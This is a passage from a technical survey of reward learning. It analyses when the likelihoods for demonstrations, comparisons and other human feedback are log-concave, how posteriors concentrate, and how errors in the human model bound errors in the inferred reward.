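If the learner also sees where the person goes next, the valley can disappear. Suppose that the environment is deterministic, γ = 1, and the learner sees the trajectory through to its end. Each action then contributes its reward, plus the V of the state it leads to, minus the V of the state it starts from. When we add up the log-probabilities, every intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving

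log P(ξ) = θ·Φ(ξ) − V(s₀),

where s₀ is the starting state. Because V(s₀) is the log-sum-exp over all trajectories from s₀, the result is the whole-trajectory model again, and it is log-concave.

In the gridworld, suppose the person goes up and continues to the destination worth θ. Under the soft model, this path has probability e^θ/(e^θ + e^(10−θ) + e^6). Its logarithm is −10.02 at θ = 0, −1.55 at θ = 5 and −0.02 at θ = 10, and it is concave throughout.

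Cutting off the end of a trajectory breaks the cancellation, leaving the V of the last observed state with a plus sign. This happens with the single action "up", which is a trajectory cut off after one step. Cutting off the beginning does no harm, because the sum is still a linear term minus the V of the first observed state.

Discounting also prevents the terms from canceling, but in a deterministic environment the likelihood of a complete trajectory remains log-concave because each intermediate state contributes −(1 − γ)V, which is concave. Gleave and Toyer restore exact cancellation by multiplying the log-probability of step t by γ^t, but the weighted likelihood is then no longer a probability distribution over trajectories.

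The cancellation also requires V to be the soft maximum. In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, people make Boltzmann choices but value each future state as if they would act perfectly from then on. Q therefore contains an ordinary maximum, which does not cancel the log-sum-exp in the choice probabilities. In the gridworld, even the log-likelihood of the complete path to the destination worth θ is then not concave, because its slope jumps from 0.27 to 1.73 at θ = 5, and the slope of a concave function never increases.

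### Chance events and finite data

When chance affects the next state, each step leaves a gap, E[V(s′)] − V(s_next), between the expected value of the next state and the value of the state that followed. Suppose "up" succeeds half the time and otherwise ends the episode with no reward, and the alternative is worth 3. If success is worth U = log(e^θ + e^(10−θ)), then "up" has Q = U/2.

- If the person goes up and fails, the log-likelihood is U/2 − V(s₀). It is −0.13 at θ = 0 and θ = 10 but −0.77 at θ = 5, so it isn't concave, even though the learner has seen the whole episode.
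- If the person goes up, gets through and continues to the destination worth θ, the log-likelihood is θ − U/2 − V(s₀), which is concave.

One demonstration of each kind gives a total of θ − 2V(s₀), which is concave because the U terms cancel. In general, the gaps average out as the outcome frequencies in the data approach their true values. Gleave and Toyer note that this cancellation is exact for the true distribution of demonstrations but only approximate for a finite sample.

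The standard algorithm nevertheless leaves out the gaps. It maximizes the average total reward of the demonstrations minus V(s₀). This objective is concave for any dataset but can mislead when there are few demonstrations. For the single failed attempt, it peaks at θ = 5, where the exact likelihood has its valley, because it treats the failure as something the person chose. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) derives an exact gradient that includes the gaps, because the approximation was not good enough for the problem it studies.

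Two related works show that concavity depends on the objective. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) proves that its likelihood problem is concave for linear rewards, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global optimum. *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (2022) proves a similar result, but notes that the undiscounted likelihood of one dataset from earlier work is not concave.

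A two-stage method also gives a concave objective, even for single actions and with chance events. The value Q bends upward because the person's plan changes with θ. In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller proposed estimating the later behavior from the data first, then holding it fixed while fitting θ. Rawat and Rust show that Q then becomes a linear function of θ plus a known correction for the noise in later choices. For instance, if 90% of people who go up continue to the destination worth θ, "up" has the value 0.8θ + 1.33, and its log-probability is concave. The method needs data on what people do later, and errors in the first stage make it less precise than maximizing the full likelihood.

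None of these methods guarantees a unique reward. For any function h of the state, adding γE[h(s′)] − h(s) to the reward leaves behavior unchanged in a long-running environment. If the features can express such a change, the likelihood is flat in that direction, but rewards that differ only by this change can predict different behavior once the dynamics change. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Haoyang Cao and colleagues that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant.

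### Other feedback as a choice among trajectories

People also reveal what they want when they push a robot's arm aside, switch the robot off or tell it to keep off the rug. Jeon and colleagues describe these as reward-rational choices. Each type of feedback has a set of options and a grounding, which maps each option to a trajectory or a probability distribution over trajectories. In their model, the person makes a Boltzmann choice among the options based on the expected reward of each option's grounding.

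If the grounding does not depend on θ, the expected reward of each option is linear in θ. The log-likelihood is then again a linear term minus a log-sum-exp, so one proof covers the whole framework, provided the noise level is known.

| Feedback | Options | Grounding of each option | Log-concave in θ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories | The trajectory itself | Yes |
| Demonstration | All possible trajectories | The trajectory itself | Yes |
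| Physical correction | All possible pushes | The robot's path, smoothly bent by the push | Yes |
| Off switch | Switch off or do nothing | Stopping in place, or carrying on | Yes |
| Instruction | All relevant instructions | An even mix of the trajectories that fit it | Yes |
| Proxy reward, a designer's imperfect attempt at the reward | All reward functions the designer might write | What the robot does in training under that reward | Yes |
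| Praise or punishment | Praise or punish | The robot's trajectory, or the one the person expected | Yes, if the expected trajectory is fixed |
| State left behind | All possible states | An even mix of the pasts that end there | Yes |
| Single action | All actions in the current state | The action, valued by Q | Not in general |

The condition on praise and punishment matters because what people expect may depend on what they want. If a person expects the best available trajectory under their own reward, the reward of that trajectory is a maximum of linear functions of θ, so it is convex. Praise depends on the robot's reward minus this maximum. That difference is concave, so the likelihood of praise is still log-concave. Punishment depends on the reverse difference, which is convex, so its likelihood can have several peaks. Like the answer "not A", punishment shows only that something else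 was better, not what it was. The section on choices shaped by plans covers a similar maximum, which arises when people judge behavior by regret.

Jeon and colleagues combine different types of feedback by multiplying their likelihoods, which preserves log-concavity. They also warn that when the set of options a person chose from is unstated, the learner may get it wrong. If a demonstrator takes the long way because they don't know about a shortcut, a model that counts the shortcut as one of their options will wrongly infer that the demonstrator dislikes something about it, and a log-concave likelihood doesn't prevent this error.

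### Evidence with hidden steps

Sometimes the learner sees only the result of a person's actions. An unbroken vase in a busy room suggests that the people there took care to avoid it. Shah and colleagues built an algorithm that infers rewards from a single such state, using the maximum causal entropy model for the person's unseen actions. Their simulated tests included a room with a vase, an orchard with two apples in a basket, and a toy train that ran on batteries.

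To find the probability of the observed state, the algorithm sums over every past that could have led to it. In a deterministic environment with a known starting point and no discounting, this gives

log P(s) = log Σ_(ξ ending in s) exp(θ·Φ(ξ)) − log Σ_(all ξ) exp(θ·Φ(ξ)).

Both terms are convex in θ, so their difference need not be concave. Suppose two routes lead to the observed state, one worth θ and the other 10 − θ, and a third route, worth 6, leads elsewhere. The likelihood is then the same as for the soft version of "up", with a log-probability of −0.02 at θ = 0 and θ = 10 and −0.86 at θ = 5. The log-likelihood can therefore fail to be concave when the past is unobserved, as it can when the future is unobserved.

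Shah and colleagues use gradient ascent to maximize this likelihood together with a Gaussian prior. At each step, the gradient is an average over possible pasts, weighted by their probability under the current θ. In the two-route example, an algorithm that starts near θ = 1 gives nearly all the weight to the route worth 10 − θ, so it moves further toward that explanation.

Even when the algorithm found a useful reward, the evidence could fail to distinguish between a person's possible motives. In the train test, one of two batteries was missing and the train was running. The algorithm inferred both that the person wanted the train to run and that they disliked batteries, because either preference would explain the scene. The robot still correctly delivered the remaining battery.

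Another test shows that coverage matters. When a vase stood far from any sensible path to the person's goal, the fact that it was unbroken gave almost no information, and the robot broke the vase on the way to its own goal. When the algorithm instead treated every starting position as equally likely, it considered paths that passed the vase, and the robot avoided the vase.

Jeon and colleagues offer a different formula for the same evidence, listed in the table as "state left behind". They average the rewards of the possible pasts and then take the exponential, which makes the likelihood log-concave. But in the two-route example, the average of θ and 10 − θ is always 5, so the observed state has probability 0.27 whatever θ is. The formula therefore removes the valley along with all the information about θ. It works better when the possible pasts have similar features, and in their rug-avoidance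 example it was as informative as a correction or an instruction.

### Neural-network rewards

A neural network computes a reward r_w(x) from an option x using weights w, which take the place of θ. The log-likelihood of choosing A over B, log σ(r_w(A) − r_w(B)), is still concave in the two rewards, but it need not be concave in w because the rewards are not linear in the weights.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose the reward difference between A and B is w₁w₂, the product of one weight in each of two layers, and that a person picks A in nine of ten comparisons. The likelihood is highest wherever w₁w₂ = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. These points form two separate curves, one with both weights positive and the other with both negative. Halfway between the points (1.48, 1.48) and (−1.48, −1.48), both weights are zero and the likelihood is only about a fortieth of its maximum. The gradient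 is also zero there, so gradient ascent starting at that point would never move.

The two curves represent the same reward function, so it does not matter which one the algorithm finds. Larger networks have many such duplicates, since swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged. A local peak that represents a different, worse reward function is a problem, and concavity in the reward values does not rule it out.

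Several of the guarantees survive in a weaker form:

- **Fixed features.** If developers freeze the network and fit only a final linear layer, the likelihood is log-concave in that layer's weights, though the fit can be no better than the frozen features allow.
- **A prior on the reward values.** A Gaussian prior still makes the posterior for comparisons strongly log-concave if it applies directly to the rewards of the options, but not if it applies to the network's weights.
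- **A flexible network.** If the network can give every option any reward, and the comparisons meet Ford's condition, all the best-fitting weights produce the same reward differences among those options. But when most options appear in only one comparison, as can happen with responses from a language model, Ford's condition fails, and only a prior or early stopping keeps the differences finite.

The log-likelihood of demonstrations is concave in the reward values under the same conditions that made it concave in θ for linear rewards. Under the soft model, it is concave for complete deterministic trajectories but may not be for single actions.

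These results don't establish that training will find the best weights. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) points out that earlier optimality results for maximum likelihood methods covered only linear rewards, and analyzes global optimality for overparameterized networks, which have more weights than they need to fit the data. Proofs of this kind often use the fact that, under suitable scaling, the weights of a very wide network barely change during training. The rewards are then almost linear in the weights near the starting point, so much of the linear theory applies.

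Other guarantees concern the decisions that a learned reward leads to, rather than its weights. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the estimate instead of the truth. The bound depends on the network's architecture and is tighter when people prefer the best action with a probability well away from one half. Such clear preferences are good evidence of the sign of a reward difference, which is all that choosing the better action requires, even though saturation makes them poor evidence of its size.

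In large environments, learners often approximate Q with a neural network because computing it exactly would take too long. Rawat and Rust warn that the fitting problem can have many local optima, so that a small change in θ makes the approximate Q jump. The computed likelihood can then be discontinuous in θ, even if the reward is linear and the exact likelihood is smooth and log-concave.

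## How curvature concentrates the posterior

A log-concave posterior cannot have separate peaks, but it can still be very wide. Its width depends on the curvature of its logarithm, which comes from the prior, the number of answers and the choice of questions.

### What a log-concave posterior makes easier

A credible region is a set of parameters that contains a stated share of the posterior probability, such as 90%. The smallest such region consists of every θ whose posterior density exceeds some threshold. If the posterior is log-concave, this region is convex, so if it contains two reward functions, it also contains every weighted average of them. In the mislaid key example with a flat prior, by contrast, the smallest 90% region is two separate intervals around 2.20 and −2.20, and the midpoint of the two peaks lies outside both.

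Convex regions also make cautious decisions easier to compute. Zhu and colleagues score a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by the lowest reward it would earn under any θ in a confidence region, the non-Bayesian counterpart of a credible region. This minimum has a simple formula because their region is an ellipsoid and their reward is linear.

Most posteriors over rewards have no closed form, so learners draw samples from them. A Langevin algorithm does this by repeatedly moving θ a small step uphill on the log posterior and adding random noise. If two runs start at different points but use the same random noise, the noise doesn't change the gap between them. If the posterior is also log-concave, small uphill steps never widen that gap. If the negative log posterior has curvature of at least m everywhere, the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−mt), where t is the running time, so the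 starting point soon has little effect on the samples.

With two peaks, the runs can settle in different places. Suppose the mislaid key covers 100 answers, with 90 for one option and 10 for the other. The valley between the peaks is then about 2 × 10^(−16) times their height, and a run that starts on one side will practically never reach the other. Sampling errors like this can reduce reward. *On Thompson Sampling with Langevin Algorithms* (Mazumdar, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2020) studies a method that repeatedly draws one θ from the posterior and takes the action that looks best under it. The paper cites a 2019 result that a constant error in the sampled distribution can make this method keep losing reward at a steady rate.

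Pólya–Gamma augmentation is another way to sample the posterior when answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and the prior is Gaussian. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) credits it with making Bayesian logistic models practical. The method adds hidden variables to the model, chosen so that θ has a normal distribution once their values are fixed. It then alternates between drawing the hidden variables given θ and drawing θ given the hidden variables.

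### What strong log-concavity adds

A log-concave posterior can be arbitrarily wide, and its tails may fall only exponentially. For example, if the prior is flat and A is picked in nine of ten comparisons, the posterior falls like e^(−θ) for large θ. About 0.8% of the probability then lies above θ = 7, where the odds of picking A would be about 1,100 to 1.

Strong log-concavity controls both the width and the tails. Write the posterior density as proportional to e^(−ψ(θ)), and suppose ψ has curvature of at least m > 0 at every θ and in every direction. If θ has d components, then:

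- the variance of θ in any direction is at most 1/m, so the covariance matrix is at most I/m;
- the mean squared distance from the peak is at most d/m;
- the probability that θ exceeds its mean by more than t in any given direction is at most e^(−mt²/2).

The first bound follows from an inequality that Herm Brascamp and Elliott Lieb published in 1976. For any smooth function f of θ,

Var f(θ) ≤ E[∇f(θ)ᵀ (∇²ψ(θ))⁻¹ ∇f(θ)],

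where ∇f is the gradient of f and ∇²ψ is the matrix of second derivatives of ψ. *Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions* (2025) derives the covariance bound in a few lines. Let f be the component of θ along a unit vector v. Its gradient is v everywhere, and since ψ has curvature of at least m, the right-hand side is at most 1/m. The bound cannot be improved in general, because a normal distribution with covariance I/m attains it. *An extremal property of the normal distribution, with a discrete analog* (2018) shows that no other distribution does.

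The second bound has a short, separate proof. If θ̃ is the posterior's peak, integration by parts shows that the average of ∇ψ(θ)·(θ − θ̃) over the posterior equals d. The slope of ψ is zero at θ̃ and grows at a rate of at least m with distance from it, so ∇ψ(θ)·(θ − θ̃) is at least m‖θ − θ̃‖² at every θ. The average of ‖θ − θ̃‖² is therefore at most d/m.

The third bound makes the tails sub-Gaussian, meaning that they fall at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. It follows from the logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which Saumard and Wellner list among the consequences of strong log-concavity. It is much stronger than a bound on the variance. With m = 22, the variance bound limits the probability that a given weight lies more than 1 from its mean to 4.5%, while the sub-Gaussian bound limits it to about 0.003%.

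A single number m describes only the direction with the least curvature. *Expectation Propagation in the large-data limit* (2015) gives a matrix version of the covariance bound: if ∇²ψ is at least some fixed matrix M everywhere, the covariance is at most M⁻¹. This version allows for a learner that is certain about one combination of weights and uncertain about another.

### From the peak to the truth

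These bounds measure distance from the posterior's own center, and they hold no matter how the answers were produced. Showing that the posterior concentrates around θ* also requires assuming something about the data. Mazumdar and colleagues make three assumptions.

1. For every possible observation, the negative log-likelihood lies between two parabolas that touch it at θ*, one with curvature m and the other with curvature L.
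2. The true distribution of the observations has a density that is strongly log-concave in the observation, with constant ν. A small change in the observation also changes the slope of the log-likelihood at θ* by at most L times as much.
3. The prior is log-concave, and the slope of its logarithm does not change too abruptly.

Their theorem then says that after n observations, a draw from the posterior lies within

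√( (2e/(mn)) · [d + log R + (32 + 8dκ²) log(1/δ)] )

of θ* with probability at least 1 − δ. Here m is the curvature from one observation, κ is the larger of L/m and L/ν, and R is the highest prior density divided by the prior density at θ*. A prior that rates the truth as implausible makes R large, but the cost is only logarithmic and fades as n grows. The distance shrinks as 1/√n, and the bound holds for every n rather than only in the limit.

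The proof follows a continuous version of the Langevin algorithm whose long-run distribution is the posterior. The second assumption keeps the average slope of the log-likelihood at θ* close to zero, so the data do not push the process far from θ*. The first assumption ensures that the process drifts back toward θ* whenever it moves away.

The formula's constants are loose. For 1,000 measurements of a single number with unit-variance normal noise and a flat prior, the formula implies that 95% of posterior draws fall within 0.81 of the truth. The exact distance, averaging over datasets, is about 0.09.

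Comparisons do not satisfy the assumptions as stated. An answer takes one of two values, so it has no density to be log-concave, and when d is greater than 1, a single answer leaves the likelihood flat in most directions. The argument still works with two substitutions. First, the gradient that one answer contributes at θ* is at most as long as the feature difference, and it averages to zero if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, so the total gradient from n independent answers grows only like √n. Second, it is enough for the dataset as a whole to supply curvature in every direction.

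### The curvature of Bradley–Terry data

Let xᵢ be the difference in features between the two options in question i. With a Gaussian prior of precision λ, meaning variance 1/λ for each weight, the second derivatives of the negative log posterior form the matrix

∇²ψ(θ) = λI + Σᵢ σ′(θ·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ.

Here σ′(x) is the curvature of one Bradley–Terry answer, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)). If every reward difference θ·xᵢ lies between −B and B, each σ′(θ·xᵢ) is at least σ′(B). Let the coverage α be the smallest average of (v·xᵢ)² over all unit vectors v, or equivalently the smallest eigenvalue of the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ. The posterior then has curvature of at least

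m = λ + n · σ′(B) · α.

The product σ′(B)·α is a lower bound on the dataset's curvature constant c. This bound applies only where the reward differences stay within B, so the prior must exclude every θ that gives a larger difference. The remaining region is convex, and all three bounds from strong log-concavity still hold after this truncation.

Take d = 5, λ = 1, n = 1,000 and α = 0.2. If every xᵢ has length 1, α = 0.2 is the best possible coverage, because the averages of (v·xᵢ)² along five perpendicular directions add up to 1.

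| B | σ′(B) | m | Bound on root-mean-square distance from the peak, √(d/m) | Answers needed for a bound of 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 40.3 | 0.35 | about 530 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 22.0 | 0.48 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 2.3 | 1.47 | about 15,800 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 1.01 | 2.23 | about 2.3 million |

At B = 10, a thousand answers barely lower the bound from the 2.24 that the prior gives alone. But the bound assumes that every question's reward difference is as large as B allows. If B = 5 but most of the posterior lies where the differences are near 1, the actual spread will be close to the 0.35 in the first row. The original Brascamp–Lieb inequality accounts for this by averaging the inverse curvature over the posterior instead of taking the worst value.

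### How many answers a wide reward range requires

Zhu and colleagues bound the distance to θ* itself, for the maximum likelihood estimate among all θ within a fixed distance of zero. With B again as the limit on reward differences, and enough coverage to identify θ, their result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(average of ((θ̃ − θ*)·xᵢ)²) ≤ (C/σ′(B)) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where C is a constant. The left side is the typical error in the inferred reward differences on the questions in the dataset. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) converts a bound of this kind into a distance by dividing by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue, which here is √α. A dataset can therefore determine the answers to its own questions well while leaving θ uncertain.

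This bound grows like 1/σ′(B), while the posterior width grows only like 1/√σ′(B) once the data outweigh the prior. At B = 5 the factors are about 150 and 12. The bound grows faster because its proof divides the largest possible noise in an answer by the smallest possible curvature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer's variance and curvature both equal σ′(θ*·xᵢ), so no question has both the most noise and the least curvature. Large-sample theory, which Liu and colleagues review, uses the actual information in each answer and gives the smaller factor. The number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows like e^(2B) under the bound and like e^B under large-sample theory.

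Choosing more evenly matched comparisons can remove the remaining factor of e^B, which better analysis cannot do if every comparison in the dataset is lopsided. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces the exponential factor to the opponent in each comparison. Suppose two responses have rewards 5 and 8. Against a response with reward 0, they win 99.3% and 99.97% of the time, and telling them apart would take thousands of comparisons. Against a response with reward 6, they win 27% and 88% of the time, so telling them apart would take far fewer.

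Many algorithms that collect comparisons during training draw the second response from the original model, which becomes a weak opponent as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues train in stages, using each stage's policy as the opponent in the next. They prove that the number of comparisons needed for a near-optimal policy then grows polynomially with the reward range, which answers a question left open by earlier work. Their guarantee covers the policy's quality, not the distance from θ̃ to θ*, so the learner may find the best response without knowing how much worse the worst one is. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) places this result in a line of work that avoids the exponential factor by optimizing the probability of winning comparisons instead of the reward.

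Other guarantees show no exponential factor because they assume a narrow range of rewards. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, define the Bradley–Terry model with rewards between 0 and 1. Two rewards then differ by at most 1, and 1/σ′(1) is only about 5. But this also means that people never prefer one response to another more than 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues point out that in practice people often prefer one response almost every time.

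### Directions that the questions leave flat

More answers increase m only if the questions cover every direction. Suppose that in the five-feature example, with B = 2, all 1,000 answers concern the same pair of options. The data add curvature along one direction and none along the other four, so m stays at 1. The matrix version of the covariance bound limits the variance to about 0.01 in the covered direction and 1 in each of the others, which limits the root-mean-square distance from the posterior mean to about 2.0. Spreading the same number of answers evenly over the five directions lowers that limit to 0.48.

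Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, give an example of a misleading flat direction. A manufacturer observes two customers choosing between two cars that differ in price and fuel economy. A car's utility is the customer's income multiplied by a weighted sum of price and fuel economy. The weights (−1, 8/3) and (1, 0) predict the same choices between these cars. Under the first, richer customers lean toward cheaper cars, other things being equal, and under the second they lean toward more expensive ones. Zhao and colleagues note that this difference may not matter for predicting how new customers will choose between the same two cars, but it would matter for a third car with a different balance of price and economy.

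A prior hides this problem without solving it. With independent standard normal priors on the two weights and unlimited answers about these two cars, the posterior for the weight on price has mean 0.64 and standard deviation 0.6. The learner would assign 86% probability to richer customers leaning toward more expensive cars.

When each item has its own score instead of features, coverage depends on the graph that links every pair of items people have compared. If the graph splits into two unconnected groups, the likelihood has a flat direction even when the sum of the scores is fixed. Raising every score in one group by the same amount, and lowering every score in the other by the same amount to keep the sum fixed, doesn't change the prediction for any compared pair. For example, if two film clubs never rate the same film, their ratings provide no evidence about whose films are better.

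A connected graph can still have poor coverage. If ten items form a chain and people compare only neighbors, the coverage is about 0.011, compared with 0.22 when they compare every pair equally often. If all the rewards are close together, the chain needs 20 times as many answers for the same curvature. If the items are instead one reward unit apart and the chain follows their reward order, most comparisons between distant items have nearly certain answers, and the advantage of comparing every pair falls to a factor of at most 1.4. A good set of questions must therefore balance coverage against saturation.

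Random questions can be efficient for large collections. Fang and colleagues review proofs that when pairs are chosen at random, the largest score error tends to zero as the number of items grows, even at about the lowest density of pairs that keeps the graph connected. For 1,000 items, that is roughly 3,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs. A designer who can choose questions one at a time can do better. Liu and colleagues describe methods that pick the questions expected to add the most information given the current estimate of θ. These methods favor questions with large feature differences and uncertain outcomes.

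Poor coverage can also lead to bad decisions. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions in which choosing the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many answers the learner collects. An action that rarely appears in the data can look best because its reward is overestimated by chance. Their cautious method discounts such actions by judging each action by its lowest plausible reward, and its loss shrinks as 1/√n.

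### Unanimous answers

Even with full coverage, answers can be too consistent to determine the size of θ. This happens under what statisticians call separation, when some weight vector ranks the preferred option higher in every comparison. The likelihood then has no finite maximum, as with ten picks out of ten.

Separation is common when there are many features. If there are no more answers than features, and the feature differences are linearly independent, some θ fits every answer perfectly, even if people answered at random. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so this can happen with any dataset of up to 4,096 comparisons.

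A Gaussian prior restores a finite peak, as does the equivalent ridge penalty, which subtracts (λ/2)‖θ‖² from the log-likelihood. But the prior then largely determines the estimate. In the one-feature example, if a person picks A all ten times, the posterior peaks at 1.63 when the prior has standard deviation 1 and at 5.25 when it has standard deviation 10. The second posterior is so skewed that its mean is about 9.8. With the narrower prior, another 90 picks of A would move the peak only to 3.36. Restricting θ to a bounded region, as Zhu and colleagues do, also gives a finite estimate, but under separation that estimate lies on the boundary the designer chose.

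Fang and colleagues describe gamma priors on the strengths e^μ, which allow exact sampling for the Plackett–Luce model. These priors are log-concave in μ, but not strongly so. The log density of μ is aμ − b·e^μ plus a constant, where a and b are positive, and its curvature b·e^μ approaches zero as μ decreases. An item that loses every comparison therefore still has a proper posterior, but the lower tail of that posterior is exponential instead of Gaussian.

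### What the posterior approaches when the model is wrong

Even if the assumed model is wrong, the posterior concentrates around the best-fitting parameter. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves this for a Bradley–Terry model with feature weights that sum to one and an unknown noise scale, provided the prior does not rule out the best-fitting values. The proof replaces the weights and the scale with their ratio, which makes the expected loss convex.

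The posterior can also have the wrong width. When the model is correct and there are many answers, the posterior is approximately normal, and its covariance matches how much the estimate θ̃ would vary if one collected the data again. Bas Kleijn and Aad van der Vaart showed in 2012 that this match can fail when the model is wrong. Let V be the curvature of the expected loss at the best-fitting parameter, and let J be the covariance of the slope of a single observation's loss there. The posterior covariance approaches V⁻¹/n, but the sampling covariance of θ̃ is V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n, known as the sandwich covariance (*Variational bagging*, 2025). The two agree when J = V, as they do under a correct model. Otherwise, according to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023), credible regions can be too narrow or too wide.

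The posterior variance can be much smaller than the sampling variance when rankings are split into pairs. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on pairs taken from rankings of K responses, and Zhu and colleagues derive a sandwich formula for the variance of this estimator. Suppose that all K responses have equal rewards and a Bayesian learner treats the K(K−1)/2 pairs from each ranking as independent. Each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the best-fitting parameter is correct, but the sampling variance of the estimated reward differences is (K + 1)/3 times the posterior variance. With many rankings of four responses, a nominal 95% interval contains the true reward difference about 87% of the time. With nine responses, it does so about 72% of the time.

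Replacing the posterior covariance with the sandwich covariance corrects the width of these intervals but not their center. The person in the earlier example is noisier than the model assumes and chooses with probability σ(r/2). If the true θ is 2 and each question offers one unit of the feature, the posterior concentrates at 1. The posterior and sandwich covariances agree here, so the correction leaves the width unchanged and does not reveal the error. The true θ is more than four posterior standard deviations from the center after 100 answers, and about fourteen after 1,000. The distance between the best-fitting and true parameters, which the next section bounds, does not shrink as answers accumulate.

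## How an error in the human model becomes an error in the reward

When the human model is wrong, a learner with unlimited answers converges to a best-fitting parameter that usually differs from θ*. Hong and colleagues ask how large this difference can be when the model is only slightly wrong. Nobody has an exact model of human choice, so reward learning would be unlikely to work if slight errors routinely ruined the inferred reward. If the inferred reward instead improves as the model does, research on human behavior will make reward learning more accurate.

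They prove a result in each direction. In both results, the reward error is the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖², and the model's error is the KL divergence from the true choice probabilities to the assumed ones. K(θ) is this divergence, averaged over the questions, when the assumed model uses the parameter θ. The human model's own error is K(θ*), the divergence when it has the right reward.

### A small change that ruins the inference

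In Theorem 2, the negative result, Hong and colleagues take a fixed record of behavior, change the human policy slightly at exactly the actions in that record, and show that the reward error can then be arbitrarily large. Their example is a bandit problem, in which a person faces the same decision repeatedly and earlier choices don't affect later ones.

Suppose the learner observes a single action and assumes that a person with parameter θ picks a number from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1. Someone picks 0, so the learner infers θ̃ = 0. Real people follow this model, except that one time in a million, those with θ = 100 instead pick uniformly from an interval around 0 that is a millionth of a unit wide. Inside that interval, the density of their picks is 1, while for everyone else it is at most 0.4, so the maximum likelihood estimate under the true choice rule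 is 100. The KL divergence between the two rules is about 0.005 at θ = 100 and zero everywhere else, yet the learner's error is 100. If the exception applied to people with θ = 1,000 instead, with the probability and the interval width both a hundred times smaller, the error would be 1,000 and the KL divergence would be about the same.

The assumed model in this example is strongly log-concave with c = 1, so log-concavity does not prevent the failure. However, a person with θ* = 100 produces the record that causes the failure only once in a million times, so the squared error of 10,000 adds only 0.01 to the expected squared error for this person.

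Without log-concavity, a small modeling error can cause as large an error in the reward on ordinary records, however long they are. Take the gridworld in which going up is worth max(θ, 10 − θ) and the alternative is worth 6. The probability of "up" is the same at θ = 0 and θ = 10, so the learner needs a second question to distinguish them. Suppose that question compares A and B, whose reward difference is 0.01(θ − 5). If θ* = 10, the model predicts that the person will pick A 51.2% of the time, but the person has a slight bias toward B and picks A 48.8% of the time. The learner then infers θ = 0, which fits both questions perfectly. Its error is 10, although K(θ*) is only about 0.0006.

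### The bound under strong log-concavity

By Theorem 3, if the likelihood is strongly log-concave with constant c, the expected squared reward error is at most 2/c times the KL divergence. The proof for unlimited data is short.

1. Let ℓ(θ) be the expected training loss, the average of minus the log-probability that the assumed model gives to people's answers. It equals a constant plus K(θ), which is the decomposition that Pukdee and colleagues prove for the Bradley–Terry model.
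2. The best-fitting parameter θ̃ minimizes ℓ, so the slope of ℓ is zero there. If ℓ has curvature of at least c all along the line from θ̃ to θ*, then ℓ(θ*) − ℓ(θ̃) ≥ (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².
3. The constant cancels from the left-hand side, which leaves K(θ*) − K(θ̃). Since K(θ̃) cannot be negative, this is at most K(θ*).

Together these steps give

‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · [K(θ*) − K(θ̃)] ≤ (2/c) · K(θ*).

If the learner restricts θ to a convex region that contains θ*, the minimum may lie on the boundary, where the slope need not be zero. The bound still holds, because ℓ cannot slope downward from its minimum toward another point in the region.

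The argument uses the curvature of the assumed model only. The true choice rule can depend on θ in any way, because only its probabilities at θ* enter the bound. In a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan instead describes the condition as a requirement that people themselves act in a log-concave way, which "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost." The unlimited-data bound doesn't require this of people. A designer can secure the curvature by choosing a suitable model and suitable questions, even if human behavior is not log-concave.

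Human behavior does determine K(θ*), but a learner cannot calculate it from its own data because it doesn't know θ*. Estimating it takes a separate experiment with people whose rewards are known, for instance because the experimenter pays them by a stated formula. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also object to the distance measure, to the assumption of a unique best-fitting reward and to strong log-concavity itself, which the next section discusses.

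### What finite data add

The published proof of Theorem 3 contains a slip. It treats one term as a KL divergence at θ̃, which would average over answers generated at θ̃, but the term averages over answers generated at θ*. This matters because a KL divergence is never negative, whereas an average of the same log-ratio over other answers can be negative. The unlimited-data argument above does not use this step.

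With n answers, the second step still works if ℓ is the loss on the actual record. After averaging over possible records, the bound becomes

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · [K(θ*) + O],

where O is the average amount by which the fitted model's log-probability per answer exceeds that of the true choice rule on the training data. With unlimited data, O equals −K(θ̃), so it is zero or negative. With limited data it can be positive, because the learner chose θ̃ to suit those particular answers, including their random quirks. This is overfitting. When the assumed model is correct and there are many answers, O is about d/(2n) for d parameters.

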